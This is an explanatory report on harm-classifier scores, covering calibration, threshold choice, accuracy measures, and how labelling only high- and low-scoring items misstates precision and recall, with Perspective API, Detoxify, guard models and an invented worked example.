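# Harm classifier scores as probabilities: calibration, threshold choice and the labelling of test items

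## How a harm score becomes a decision, and how accuracy is counted

A harm classifier is a model that scores content from 0 to 1 for a kind of harm, such as toxicity, hate or a violation of a platform's policy. A higher score marks an item as more likely to be harmful. News sites use harm classifiers to sort readers' comments, chatbot developers use them to screen prompts and answers, and social scientists use them to measure abuse in collections of posts too large to read. Many of these users treat the score as a probability, so they take a comment scored 0.8 to have an 80% chance of being harmful. They cannot check whether this is correct from the accuracy figures that usually accompany a classifier.

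The best-known harm classifier is Perspective API, a free web service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017 and will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Websites and researchers send it a text and receive scores for toxicity and other attributes, such as insult and threat. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it is likely to make someone leave the conversation. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, calls it the de facto standard for measuring toxicity. At its peak, the service processed 500 million requests a day.

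Jigsaw's developer documentation explained the score as the share of people who would perceive a comment as toxic. "You are an idiot" might receive 0.8, meaning that 8 out of 10 people would see it as toxic. Others described the score more loosely. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google*, for instance, reported that the phrase "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" had a 32% probability of being toxic, against 3% for the same phrase with "French man". Hartmann and colleagues reject the probability reading altogether. They say the score does not measure the prevalence of toxicity, its severity or agreement among annotators, and that Jigsaw normalised it against a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real comment section.

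### Where the score comes from

Detoxify, an open-source set of toxicity models, has a simple design. Its developers took pretrained language models of the BERT family, which read text but do not write it, and trained them further on comments that people had rated. The model card for Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta* gives the sources as Wikipedia and Civil Comments, with up to ten annotators behind each toxicity label. For every label the network computes a number z, the logit, which can take any value. The sigmoid function then squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1:

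score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function converts a logit of 0 to 0.5, a logit of 2 to 0.88, and a logit of −2 to 0.12. Detoxify's maintainer, laurahanu on GitHub, reported that the model scored "shut up, you idiot!" 0.995 for "toxic" and 0.080 for "severe toxic". These scores correspond to logits of about 5.3 and −2.4. They add up to more than 1 because a comment can carry several labels at once, and the model applies a separate sigmoid to each.

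The sigmoid produces a score between 0 and 1, but this does not guarantee that 99.5% of the comments scored 0.995 are toxic. Training pushes the scores towards the frequencies in the training data, but they may not match the frequencies in new data. The model can overfit, or it can be used on very different text, such as comments from a video game forum when it was trained on Wikipedia discussion pages.

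A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, and its score comes from the probability of a word. Meta's Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern. It is a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to read a list of forbidden categories and a conversation, then write "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token (a word or part of a word). If the verdict is "unsafe", the model lists the violated categories on the next line. The score is the probability of the first token.

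A language model spreads its probability over its entire vocabulary, however, so some of it falls on tokens that are neither verdict. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give the usual remedy, which is to discard everything except the two verdict tokens and renormalise. With u for the logit of "unsafe" and s for the logit of "safe":

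score = e^u / (e^u + e^s)

If the model puts probability 0.60 on "unsafe", 0.20 on "safe" and 0.20 on other tokens, the score is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by e^u turns it into the sigmoid of u − s, so a guard model's score and Detoxify's have the same mathematical form. The calculation varies between developers. IBM's guard answers "Yes" or "No" to a question about risk, and *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes calculating the score by first adding up, for each word, the probabilities of all the likely tokens that contain it, whatever their capitalisation or spacing.

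This number directly measures how much more probability a model assigns to one word than to another after a particular prompt. The difference is often extreme. On one set of test prompts, Liu and colleagues found that most scores from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard lay within 0.1 of one end of the scale, and these classifiers were wrong more often than such scores imply.

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that predicts the text from the label instead of the label from the text. It hides parts of the text, measures how well it can reconstruct them assuming the text is unsafe and again assuming it is safe, and takes the sigmoid of the difference between the two log-likelihoods. The result is a probability of harm only if harmful and harmless texts are equally common, a condition that the derivation makes explicit and other designs leave implicit.

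### From score to decision

A score becomes a decision when somebody sets a threshold, and items that score at or above it are flagged, removed or sent for review. Coral, a commenting system for newsrooms, used Perspective with a default threshold of 0.8. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) describes several ways websites use Perspective's scores. Some warn commenters before they post, some sort the moderators' queue by toxicity, and some publish comments that score below a threshold without human review. The last of these relies most on the classifier, because no person reviews the harmful comments that it scores low.

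A guard can use more than one threshold. The guard in *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), which screens prompts in Bangla, refuses a prompt when the unsafe score reaches 0.43, sends it to review when no class has a probability above 0.55, and otherwise lets it through. A second setting lowers the refusal threshold to 0.35, which catches more unsafe prompts but also stops more safe ones. A guard can also apply the same threshold repeatedly, as in Na's *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), where it scores a chatbot's answer after every sentence and cuts the answer off as soon as the score reaches the threshold. Some services, such as OpenAI's moderation service, return a yes-or-no flag along with the scores. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide recommends the flag for a first pass and the scores for routing and review queues.

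Researchers who count abuse also set thresholds, and their results can depend on the choice. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, ran Perspective on tweets sent to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election. They counted two toxic tweets sent to one candidate, Ivan Lewis, at a threshold of 0.8 and ten at 0.7. The dates on which the abuse seemed to arrive also changed.

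### Counting right and wrong decisions

From here on, this report uses an invented example in which a platform receives 100,000 comments and a harm classifier scores all of them. In the example, somebody also knows which comments are harmful, which never happens in practice. A score on the border between two bands belongs to the higher band.

| Score | Comments | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
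|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 80,000 | 400 | 79,600 | 0.5% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 10,000 | 400 | 9,600 | 4% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 5,000 | 600 | 4,400 | 12% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 3,000 | 900 | 2,100 | 30% |
| 0.8–1 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |
| All | 100,000 | 3,900 | 96,100 | 3.9% |

The base rate is the share of all items in a stream that are harmful, here 3.9%. If the platform sets its threshold at 0.6, it flags the 5,000 comments in the top two bands, of which 2,500 are harmful and 2,500 harmless. It misses 1,400 harmful comments below the threshold and correctly leaves 93,600 harmless ones unflagged. The standard measures are ratios of these counts.

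| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged items that are harmful | 2,500 / 5,000 | 50% |
| Recall | Share of harmful items that are flagged | 2,500 / 3,900 | 64% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of harmless items that are flagged | 2,500 / 96,100 | 2.6% |
| Accuracy | Share of all items that get the right decision | 96,100 / 100,000 | 96.1% |

The classifier's accuracy of 96.1% is no higher than the platform would get by flagging nothing, since it would then be right about all 96,100 harmless comments and wrong about only the 3,900 harmful ones. Compared with flagging nothing, each harmful comment flagged adds one correct decision and each harmless one removes one, so at a precision of exactly 50% the gains and losses cancel. Flagging improves accuracy only when more than half of the flagged items are harmful. A platform may have good reason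 to flag at a lower precision, especially if a flag only means that a moderator takes a look, but its accuracy will then be lower than if it flagged nothing. Jigsaw's *Model Quality* page gives a more extreme example, in which one comment in 100 is toxic and calling everything non-toxic is 99% accurate.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It measures the agreement between two sets of labels, here the classifier's flags and the truth, after allowing for the agreement expected by chance:

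kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the accuracy, 0.961. Chance agreement is the accuracy the platform would get by flagging 5% of comments at random. The probability that a comment would then be both flagged and harmful is 0.05 × 0.039, and the probability that it would be neither is 0.95 × 0.961, for a total of 0.915. Kappa is (0.961 − 0.915) / (1 − 0.915), or 0.54 using the unrounded inputs. For the platform that flags nothing, chance agreement equals observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

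Kappa also depends on the mix of items, which makes it risky to compare kappas across datasets. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combined seven safety benchmarks into one test and had two language models re-label 150 of its items to check the labels. One model agreed with the existing labels at a kappa of 0.89. About half of those items were harmful, so chance agreement was about 0.5 and raw agreement must have been roughly 94%. The classifier in the example has a higher raw agreement, 96.1%, but a much lower kappa, because almost all the items in its stream are harmless and chance agreement is therefore high.

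Neither accuracy nor kappa shows which kind of mistake a classifier makes, so recall and the false-alarm rate have to be reported together. In Hu's results, Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, had an accuracy of 83%, and OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini had 85%. Gemma flagged 27% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while gpt-4.1-mini flagged 6% and missed 25%. If a forum's content resembled the benchmarks, using Gemma would annoy many innocent users, while using gpt-4.1-mini would leave a quarter of the harmful material up.

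Precision depends on the base rate, so it needs care when the test set has a different base rate from the real stream. Hu made half the test set harmful so that a model could not look good by flagging everything. If the invented classifier were tested on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless comments, drawn at random from each group, it would flag about 641 of the harmful ones and 26 of the harmless ones at the same threshold. Recall and the false-alarm rate would stay the same, but precision would rise from 50% on the real stream to 96%, and accuracy would fall to 81%. A moderator who relied on the test precision would expect 96 of every 100 flags to be correct, but on the real stream only about 50 would be.

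### Ranking items and giving probabilities

All of these measures describe decisions at one threshold. To judge the scores themselves, developers most often report the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. *Model Quality* explains it as the probability that a random harmful item gets a higher score than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random ordering, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking. In the invented example, the AUC is about 0.92 if a harmful and a harmless comment in the same band count as half a success. Unitary reports a mean AUC of 0.986 over the labels of its original Detoxify model.

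AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score in the example, so that 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.6 becomes 0.36, leaves the AUC unchanged. A platform that also lowered its threshold from 0.6 to 0.36 would flag the same comments as before, with the same precision and recall, even though the original scores and their squares cannot both be the probability of harm.

Scores are probabilities only if they are calibrated, which means that a fraction p of the items scored p are harmful. In the example, the scores in the three middle bands are too high. Only 30% of the comments in the 0.6–0.8 band are harmful, but if the scores were calibrated, between 60% and 80% would be. The 0.4–0.6 band has 12% and the 0.2–0.4 band 4%, also far too low for calibrated scores. The rates in the bottom band (0.5%) and the top band (80%) are compatible with calibrated scores, so checking only those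 two bands would not reveal the problem.

Perspective also ranked the election tweets well but gave poor probabilities. Vidgen and colleagues took 1,000 tweets spread evenly over the range of scores and had five annotators label each one. Perspective's AUC against the majority label was 0.899, but a score of about 0.7 corresponded to only about a 0.2 probability of toxicity. The annotators often disagreed, but the curve fitted to each annotator's labels lay well below Perspective's scores. Vidgen and colleagues conclude that such scores are usually ordinal, so a higher score means a higher chance of abuse, but twice the score does not mean twice the chance.

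A moderator who works through a queue from the top only needs the scores to put the worst comments first. The scores must be real probabilities for an advertiser who will only appear beside content with a 99.99% chance of not being hateful (an example from Vidgen and colleagues), or for a researcher who adds up scores to estimate how much abuse a politician received.

OpenAI's earlier documentation, preserved in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, warned that its moderation scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model* presents the scores from its September 2024 model as calibrated, designed to represent the probability that content violates the relevant policy. The performance figures in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) are areas under the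 precision–recall curve, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Like AUC, this measure depends only on the order of the scores, so the figures would be the same whether or not the new scores were calibrated.

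## Stating what event the probability refers to

OpenAI describes its newer scores as the probability that the content violates the relevant policy. Many people who use harm scores are less specific and speak only of the probability that a comment is toxic, which nobody can check until they decide what would count as toxic. A forecaster can check a 40% chance of rain against a rain gauge, but a moderator has to check a toxicity score against somebody's judgement, so the result depends on who judges and what question they answer.

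### Four possible events

Suppose 40% of a site's readers find a comment toxic. The right score for the comment depends on which of four events the score refers to.

| Event | Right score for this comment | Labels that can check it |
|---|---|---|
| A random reader calls it toxic | 0.4 | Individual judgements from a sample of readers |
| Most of a panel of readers call it toxic | 0.32 for a panel of 5, 0.02 for a panel of 101 | Majority labels from panels of the same size |
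| A trained reviewer finds a policy violation | Depends on the policy | Reviewers' decisions under that policy |
| The harm is severe | Depends on how bad it is, not on how many people object | Severity ratings with a stated cut-off |

Jigsaw was referring to a random reader when it explained 0.8 as 8 out of 10 people. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* says a model trained on such ratings might turn seven toxic votes out of ten into a 70% chance that "someone" will find the comment toxic. That is correct if "someone" means one reader picked at random, but the probability is much higher if it means at least one of the people who see the comment. If each reader has a 0.4 chance of finding the example comment toxic, the probability that at least one of ten readers does is 1 − 0.6^10, or 0.994.

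If panel members are readers chosen at random, a majority of a 5-member panel will call a comment toxic with probability 0.32 when 40% of readers find it toxic. The probability falls to 0.15 for a panel of 25 and 0.02 for a panel of 101. For a comment that 60% of readers find toxic, the probabilities are 0.68, 0.85 and 0.98. A classifier that correctly predicts the majority label of a large panel should therefore give most comments a score near 0 or 1. Those scores would be badly overconfident as predictions of what one reader will think.

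Whether a comment violates a policy depends on what the policy says, not on readers' opinions. "You are an idiot" breaks a rule against personal insults but not a rule that covers only attacks on protected groups, so its probability of violation could be near 1 on one site and near 0 on another. Even under a single policy, reviewers often apply the rule inconsistently. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites research on a popular Reddit forum whose moderators disagreed on 29% of removed posts.

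Severity is a separate matter, since everyone can agree that a comment is mildly rude. Detoxify could therefore reasonably score "shut up, you idiot!" high for "toxic" and low for "severe toxic". A severity rating such as 3 out of 4 is not a probability. To get a probability, someone has to define a yes-or-no event, such as "a reviewer would rate this 3 or higher", and predict how likely it is.

### Separating opinions from slips

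The share of "toxic" labels differs slightly from the share of people who think the comment is toxic, because annotators misread comments, click the wrong button or change their minds. Gordon and colleagues developed a correction for this. They define a person's primary label as the one they would give most often if they judged the same comment many times without remembering their earlier answers, and they treat any other label as a slip.

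Repeat labels reveal how common slips are. If each label has a probability f of being a slip, two labels by the same person on the same comment differ when exactly one of them is a slip. The rate r at which people contradict themselves is then 2f(1 − f), which gives

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Gordon and colleagues applied this to a Jigsaw dataset of 1.8 million comments, which includes 100,696 repeat labels. Almost no comments had enough repeats individually, so they pooled comments with similar shares of toxic labels into 20 bands. In the band from 55% to 60% toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so f is about 0.18.

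With two possible labels, the corrected share of people who hold an opinion is

(share of labels − f) / (1 − 2f)

with negative results set to zero. For a comment that 6 of 10 annotators called toxic, this gives about 0.65. (The paper's own worked example has 54% toxic, 28% non-toxic and 18% slips, which is nearly the same ratio once the slips are gone.) At the same slip rate, a comment with 40% toxic labels would have about 35% of people who really think it toxic. Most of the disagreement is still there after the correction.

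To test a classifier, Gordon and colleagues draw ten opinions per comment from the corrected shares and compare the classifier's output with each one. They began with an imaginary "oracle" that always gives the majority label. The oracle is perfect by definition on an ordinary test set, where the majority label is treated as the truth. Against individual opinions, it had a precision of 0.77, a recall of 0.49 and a ROC AUC of 0.73, on a task where the best published model had a reported ROC AUC of 0.95. Recall is the most informative of these figures because it shows that about half the opinions that a comment was toxic came from people who were in the minority on that comment.

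The drop is much smaller on tasks where people mostly agree. When scored against individual opinions, an oracle that picks the intended meaning of an ambiguous word was still right 99.7% of the time, while one that judges the credibility of news articles was right 63% of the time.

The oracle's results, which Gordon and colleagues describe as the best that any classifier could achieve, are a limit only for classifiers that have to answer yes or no. A classifier that gives scores can do better. If three comments are found toxic by 0, 4 and 9 out of 10 readers respectively, the oracle gives them 0, 0 and 1, and its AUC against the thirty individual opinions is 0.82. A classifier that gives them 0, 0.4 and 0.9 has an AUC of 0.91, because it ranks the contested comment above the harmless one. It is also perfectly calibrated for a random reader. The fall to 0.73 therefore measures how many people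 a yes-or-no decision will displease, which a platform should want to know, but it does not limit how good a probability can be.

The figure also depends on how one estimates the slips. The oracle's AUC is 0.70 without correction and 0.81 with an alternative estimate based on patterns in each annotator's votes. Gordon and colleagues checked the method on 577 comments that some annotators had labelled at least three times. It brought the AUC 36% closer to the value based on those annotators' usual answers, so it seems to remove only part of the effect of slips.

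### The case for a single label

A platform with written rules has good reasons to want one label per comment. It has to decide whether each comment stays up, it should treat similar comments alike, and it cannot tell a user that they partly broke a rule. If the rule is clear, a reviewer who departs from it has made a mistake that a majority vote or a senior colleague can correct.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, accept this argument for tasks with a definite answer, such as counting how often a name appears in a document. They reject it for tasks such as identifying sexist language, where people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. More detailed instructions may produce agreement there, but the labels may then be less meaningful. They retell the story of UCLA researchers who worked hard to make their coders agree when sorting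 television programmes by violence. The coders did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

A more practical reply is that a single decision does not require a single label. A comment that 51% of readers find toxic gets the same majority label as one that 99% find toxic. A platform may want to remove only the second, and it can do so only if it knows the shares. Testing only on comments that everyone agrees about does not help, because the platform will still have to decide about the others.

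A single label seems right when the event is a policy violation and the labellers know the policy. It works poorly when the event is a reader's reaction. A majority vote of untrained readers is also not a policy decision, even if a developer calls it "ground truth".

Kraus and Kroll's study also shows how easily the question put to annotators can differ from the decision to be made. Kraus and Kroll were choosing between two classifiers that would stop a workplace chatbot from answering inappropriate questions. On 7,795 questions, the stricter classifier flagged 1,052 and the other flagged 87, and Cohen's kappa between them was 0.09. They took 50 questions that only the stricter classifier had flagged and asked 80 people, chosen to resemble the chatbot's users, whether each one called for a subjective or value-based response. The answers leaned towards "yes", so they preferred the stricter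 classifier. But they hadn't asked whether the chatbot should refuse the questions, and somebody can think that a question about ethics calls for an opinion and still want the chatbot to answer.

### Which readers

"A random reader" is still incomplete without the group the reader comes from. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Mason and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to flag a random comment as toxic. Tuning classifiers such as Perspective to the individual improved their accuracy by 86% on average.

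The most direct evidence on rater identity comes from *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), by Goyal, Rosen and colleagues at Google and Jigsaw. They had three pools of American raters label the same 25,500 news comments, many of which mentioned race or sexuality. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and the control pool was neither. Each comment received five ratings from each pool.

On average the pools hardly differed. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ pool, and its difference from the African American pool was not statistically significant. On individual comments the gaps could be large, and they went in both directions. For about one comment in eight, the average ratings of the control pool and the African American pool were at least one point apart on a four-point scale, and the same was true of the control pool and the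 LGBTQ pool. These are some of the most extreme cases:

| Comment | Perspective score | Control raters who said toxic | Other raters who said toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic remark that a man is "not brown enough" to be labelled a terrorist | 0.56 | 100% | 0% (African American) |
| Aside that a news story left out that the killer was black and the victims white | 0.38 | 0% | 100% (African American) |
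| "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family." | 0.50 | 80% | 0% (LGBTQ) |
| Claim that homosexuality is a deviation from normal human behaviour | 0.74 | 0% | 100% (LGBTQ) |

If these percentages held for the wider groups, the right score for the second comment would be the share of African American readers on the site. That would be 0.13 for a readership that mirrored the US population, which was 13.4% African American by the figure Goyal and colleagues used, and close to 1 on a forum with mostly African American members. Perspective's score of 0.38 would be right only for a site where 38% of readers were African American.

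The examples call for caution because they come from the 100 comments with the largest differences, and each percentage rests on five people. If two pools had identical views and a comment divided each evenly, all five people from one pool would disagree with all five from the other about once in 512 times, and the study covered thousands of comments. Comments on which the pools clearly disagreed were more likely to mention identity than those with no difference (71% against about 49%). This fits the idea that identity matters, but comments that mention identity may also be more divisive within every group. The study had no second control pool to show how far two similar groups differ by chance.

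In some cases, raters' beliefs seem to matter more than their group membership. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people to rate 15 short posts and then asked about their attitudes. The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less offensive they found the anti-Black posts (correlation −0.51). Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found posts in African American English, although Sap and colleagues had expected a difference.

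They also compared Perspective's scores with ratings of racism in a larger set of posts. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them. Both correlations are weak, and the difference between them narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). This result suggests but does not establish that the scores are closer to some readers' judgements than to others'.

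Developers can lose information about severity at the same stage. The raters in the study by Goyal and colleagues could choose "very toxic", "toxic", "unsure" or "not toxic", and the researchers trained classifiers on the fraction who chose either of the first two. A comment that all five raters found "toxic" therefore received the same value, 1, as one that all five found "very toxic", so a classifier could not learn the difference from those values.

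### What providers say their scores mean

Perspective's documentation suggests that a score refers to a random reader's judgement, but its public definition of toxicity and its labels describe different events. The definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave the discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the annotation scheme accepted either condition alone. Suppose that 40% of readers find a comment rude and 15% would leave because of it, all of them among the 40%. The probability is then 0.15 under the public definition and 0.4 under the annotation scheme. Labels collected under the scheme can only be used to check whether scores are correct under the scheme's definition.

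Researchers could test the part of the definition about leaving by observing what people do, and the evidence so far does not favour it. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. Toxic comments may still drive some people away, but predicting that someone would call a comment toxic is clearly different from predicting that they would leave.

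OpenAI's moderation scores are based on OpenAI's own policy. A forum that tolerates more or fewer insults than OpenAI needs the probability of a different event, and scores that are well calibrated for OpenAI's event may not be well calibrated for the forum's. The forum cannot add its own categories to the service's fixed set of thirteen. Hartmann and colleagues also note that the model called "omni-moderation-latest" may change while its name stays the same.

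Whoever runs an open guard model, such as Llama Guard or Google's ShieldGemma, supplies the policy in the prompt, so a site can score content against its own rules. But rewording the prompt can change the event that the score refers to, so the site has to check the scores again each time it revises its policy.

### Using a toxicity score to measure incivility

Researchers sometimes use a score for one event to measure another. The Los Angeles Times' *The mean tweets are coming from inside the House* (2022) reported on a study of 1.3 million tweets from official congressional accounts. The researchers used toxicity scores to measure incivility and concluded that it had risen by 23% between 2009 and 2019. Hartmann and colleagues list this study among those that treat toxicity as incivility without acknowledging the difference.

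*Incivility Does Not Exist* (2026), a survey experiment in *The Journal of Politics*, argues that incivility exists only as a perception that depends on the observer and the context. If so, a probability of incivility needs a named audience, as a probability of toxicity does. Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, compared Perspective's scores with human judgements of civility in American news and found toxicity models inadequate for analysing incivility there.

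Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025) made the comparison for congressional tweets. They used F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective's F1 against human coding of political incivility did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold. A classifier with an F1 of 0.33 might find half of the uncivil tweets, while three-quarters of the tweets it flagged were civil. The invented classifier from the previous section has an F1 of 0.56 at its threshold of 0.6.

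A low F1 does not by itself refute the reported rise. F1 tends to be low when the event is rare, and a poor measure can still show a trend if its errors stay the same from year to year. But the errors may have changed. For instance, if politicians began to tweet more about violent crime, toxicity scores could rise without any change in incivility. To check this, researchers would need human judgements of incivility from both the early and the late years. Adjusting the scores would not be enough, because the F1 of 0.33 is already the best over all thresholds, and a correction that keeps the tweets in the same order cannot improve it.

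## Why labelling only the highest and lowest scores misstates accuracy

Once a platform has decided which event its scores refer to, it needs people to label some comments so that it can check the scores. Labelling only the comments that the classifier scored very high or very low saves time and money, because annotators label them quickly and seldom disagree. But the resulting figures describe a mix of comments that the platform never receives, and some of them make the classifier look far more accurate than it is.

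### Choosing comments by score or by label

A test set can differ from the real stream in two ways, depending on whether someone picked the comments by score or by label. Wu and Resnick (2024) explain the difference in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, a study of how to estimate the amount of toxicity on social media.

Suppose the platform takes 100 comments at random from each of the five score bands in the invented example. Picking comments by score does not change how likely a comment scored 0.7 is to be harmful, so the harmful share within each band stays the same, apart from sampling error. The relative sizes of the bands do change, with the bottom band shrinking from 80% of the comments to 20% and the top band growing from 2% to 20%.

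To see what this does to the usual measures, write n for the number of comments in a band and h for the share of them that are harmful. Then

precision = (sum of n × h over the flagged bands) / (sum of n over the flagged bands)

recall = (sum of n × h over the flagged bands) / (sum of n × h over all bands)

Picking comments by score changes the number in each band (n) but not the share that are harmful (h). Accuracy, kappa, the false-alarm rate and AUC also combine several bands according to their size, so they change too. Only a measure that uses a single band is unaffected. For instance, at a threshold of 0.8 the platform flags only the top band, so n cancels out and precision is 80% however many comments the band contributes.

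Picking by label has the opposite effect. As in the earlier test on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless comments, it leaves recall and the false-alarm rate at their true values but raises precision. It also changes the harmful share at every score:

| Score | Harmful share in the stream | 100 comments from each band | 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 11% |
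| 0.2–0.4 | 4% | 4% | 51% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 12% | 12% | 77% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 30% | 30% | 91% |
| 0.8–1 | 80% | 80% | 99% |

The classifier's scores in the middle bands are much too high for the real stream, but they would appear too low on the half-harmful test set.

Researchers who already have a fully labelled dataset often choose test items by label. Wu and Resnick quote an older protocol that drew 200 positive and 1,000 negative items from each benchmark. A platform can't do this with fresh comments because it doesn't yet know which are harmful. It does have a score for every comment, so in practice it chooses by score. It should then expect the harmful share at each score to be right, but most other figures to be wrong.

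This depends on picking comments at random within each band. If a moderator takes the 100 highest-scoring comments instead of a random 100 from the top band, the harmful share among them will probably be above 80%, and that share will not describe the rest of the band.

### The two-band sample

Suppose the platform labels only 100 random comments from the top band and 100 from the bottom band. On average, 80 of the top-band comments and 0.5 of the bottom-band comments are harmful. With the threshold at 0.6, the classifier flags all the top-band comments and none of the bottom-band ones. It classifies an average of 179.5 of the 200 comments correctly, or 90%. Precision is 80%, and recall is 80 / 80.5, or 99%. The classifier flags half the comments, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80.

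If the platform labels 100 comments from each of the five bands and keeps the same threshold, agreement falls to 79% and kappa to 0.53, even though the classifier and the stream have not changed.

| Measure at threshold 0.6 | Whole stream | Two-band sample | Five-band sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (agreement with labels) | 96.1% | 90% | 79% |
| Precision | 50% | 80% | 55% |
| Recall | 64% | 99% | 87% |
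| False-alarm rate | 2.6% | 17% | 24% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| AUC | 0.916 | 0.913 | 0.892 |

The two-band sample contains only easy comments, so it gives a higher accuracy than the five-band sample. It does not overstate accuracy on the stream, which is 96.1%, because most of the stream is easy too. Four-fifths of the stream lies in the bottom band, where the classifier is right 99.5% of the time, but only half of the two-band sample comes from that band. The sample does inflate precision, recall and kappa. It inflates recall most, because 1,900 of the 3,900 harmful comments are in the three middle bands, which the sample leaves out.

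The sample also makes the false-alarm rate look much worse than it is. Harmless comments with very high scores are rare in the stream (400 out of 96,100), but they make up about a sixth of the harmless comments in the sample.

AUC is almost the same on the sample as on the stream because two errors nearly cancel. Almost all the harmful comments in the sample have top scores, which raises AUC, but a much larger share of the harmless comments have top scores than in the stream, which lowers it. Comparing AUC alone would therefore not reveal the problem. The five-band sample's kappa is also close to the true value by luck. With the threshold at 0.8, kappa would be 0.62 on that sample and 0.53 on the stream.

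Labelling more comments from the same two bands would shrink the margin of error but would not correct the recall estimate. With 1,000 comments from each band, the platform would still get 90% agreement and 99% recall, and that recall would still be 35 percentage points too high.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors usually confirm a diagnosis with a biopsy only when a screening test looks abnormal, so they know whether the disease is present in most patients with high test results but in few with low ones. According to the review *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, leaving out the unconfirmed patients makes sensitivity (recall) look too high and specificity (the share of healthy people whom the test clears) look too low. The two-band sample biases both measures in the same directions.

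Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the biopsied patients alone, the scan has a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, so the sensitivity is about 57% and the specificity is 91%. Using only the biopsied patients therefore overstates both the share of cancers the scan detects and its rate of false alarms.

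### The same results at every threshold

Another defect of the two-band sample matters more for choosing a threshold. The sample contains no comments scored between 0.2 and 0.8, so moving the threshold within that range does not change the decision on any comment in the sample.

| Threshold | Comments flagged | True precision | True recall | Precision on the two-band sample | Recall on the two-band sample |
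|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20,000 | 17.5% | 90% | 80% | 99% |
| 0.4 | 10,000 | 31% | 79% | 80% | 99% |
| 0.6 | 5,000 | 50% | 64% | 80% | 99% |
| 0.8 | 2,000 | 80% | 41% | 80% | 99% |

At a threshold of 0.2, the platform would flag ten times as many comments as at 0.8, and more than four in five of those flags would be wrong. Its measured precision would be 80% at both thresholds, but that figure is correct only at 0.8, where the platform flags exactly the high-scoring band from which it drew comments to label. The measured recall of 99% is wrong at every threshold in this range.

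Such a test gives a team no reason to prefer a threshold of 0.5 to 0.3 or 0.7, because the results would be the same at all three. The team might still use the test to defend its existing threshold of 0.5. It could truthfully report that its classifier agreed with human reviewers 90% of the time at that threshold, with a kappa of 0.80.

### What the unlabelled bands can hide

The platform can correct some of the error from a two-band sample because it knows how many comments each band contains. It can work out that the top band holds about 1,600 harmful comments and the bottom band about 400. But it doesn't know how many of the 18,000 comments in the middle are harmful, so it can only give a range for any figure that depends on them.

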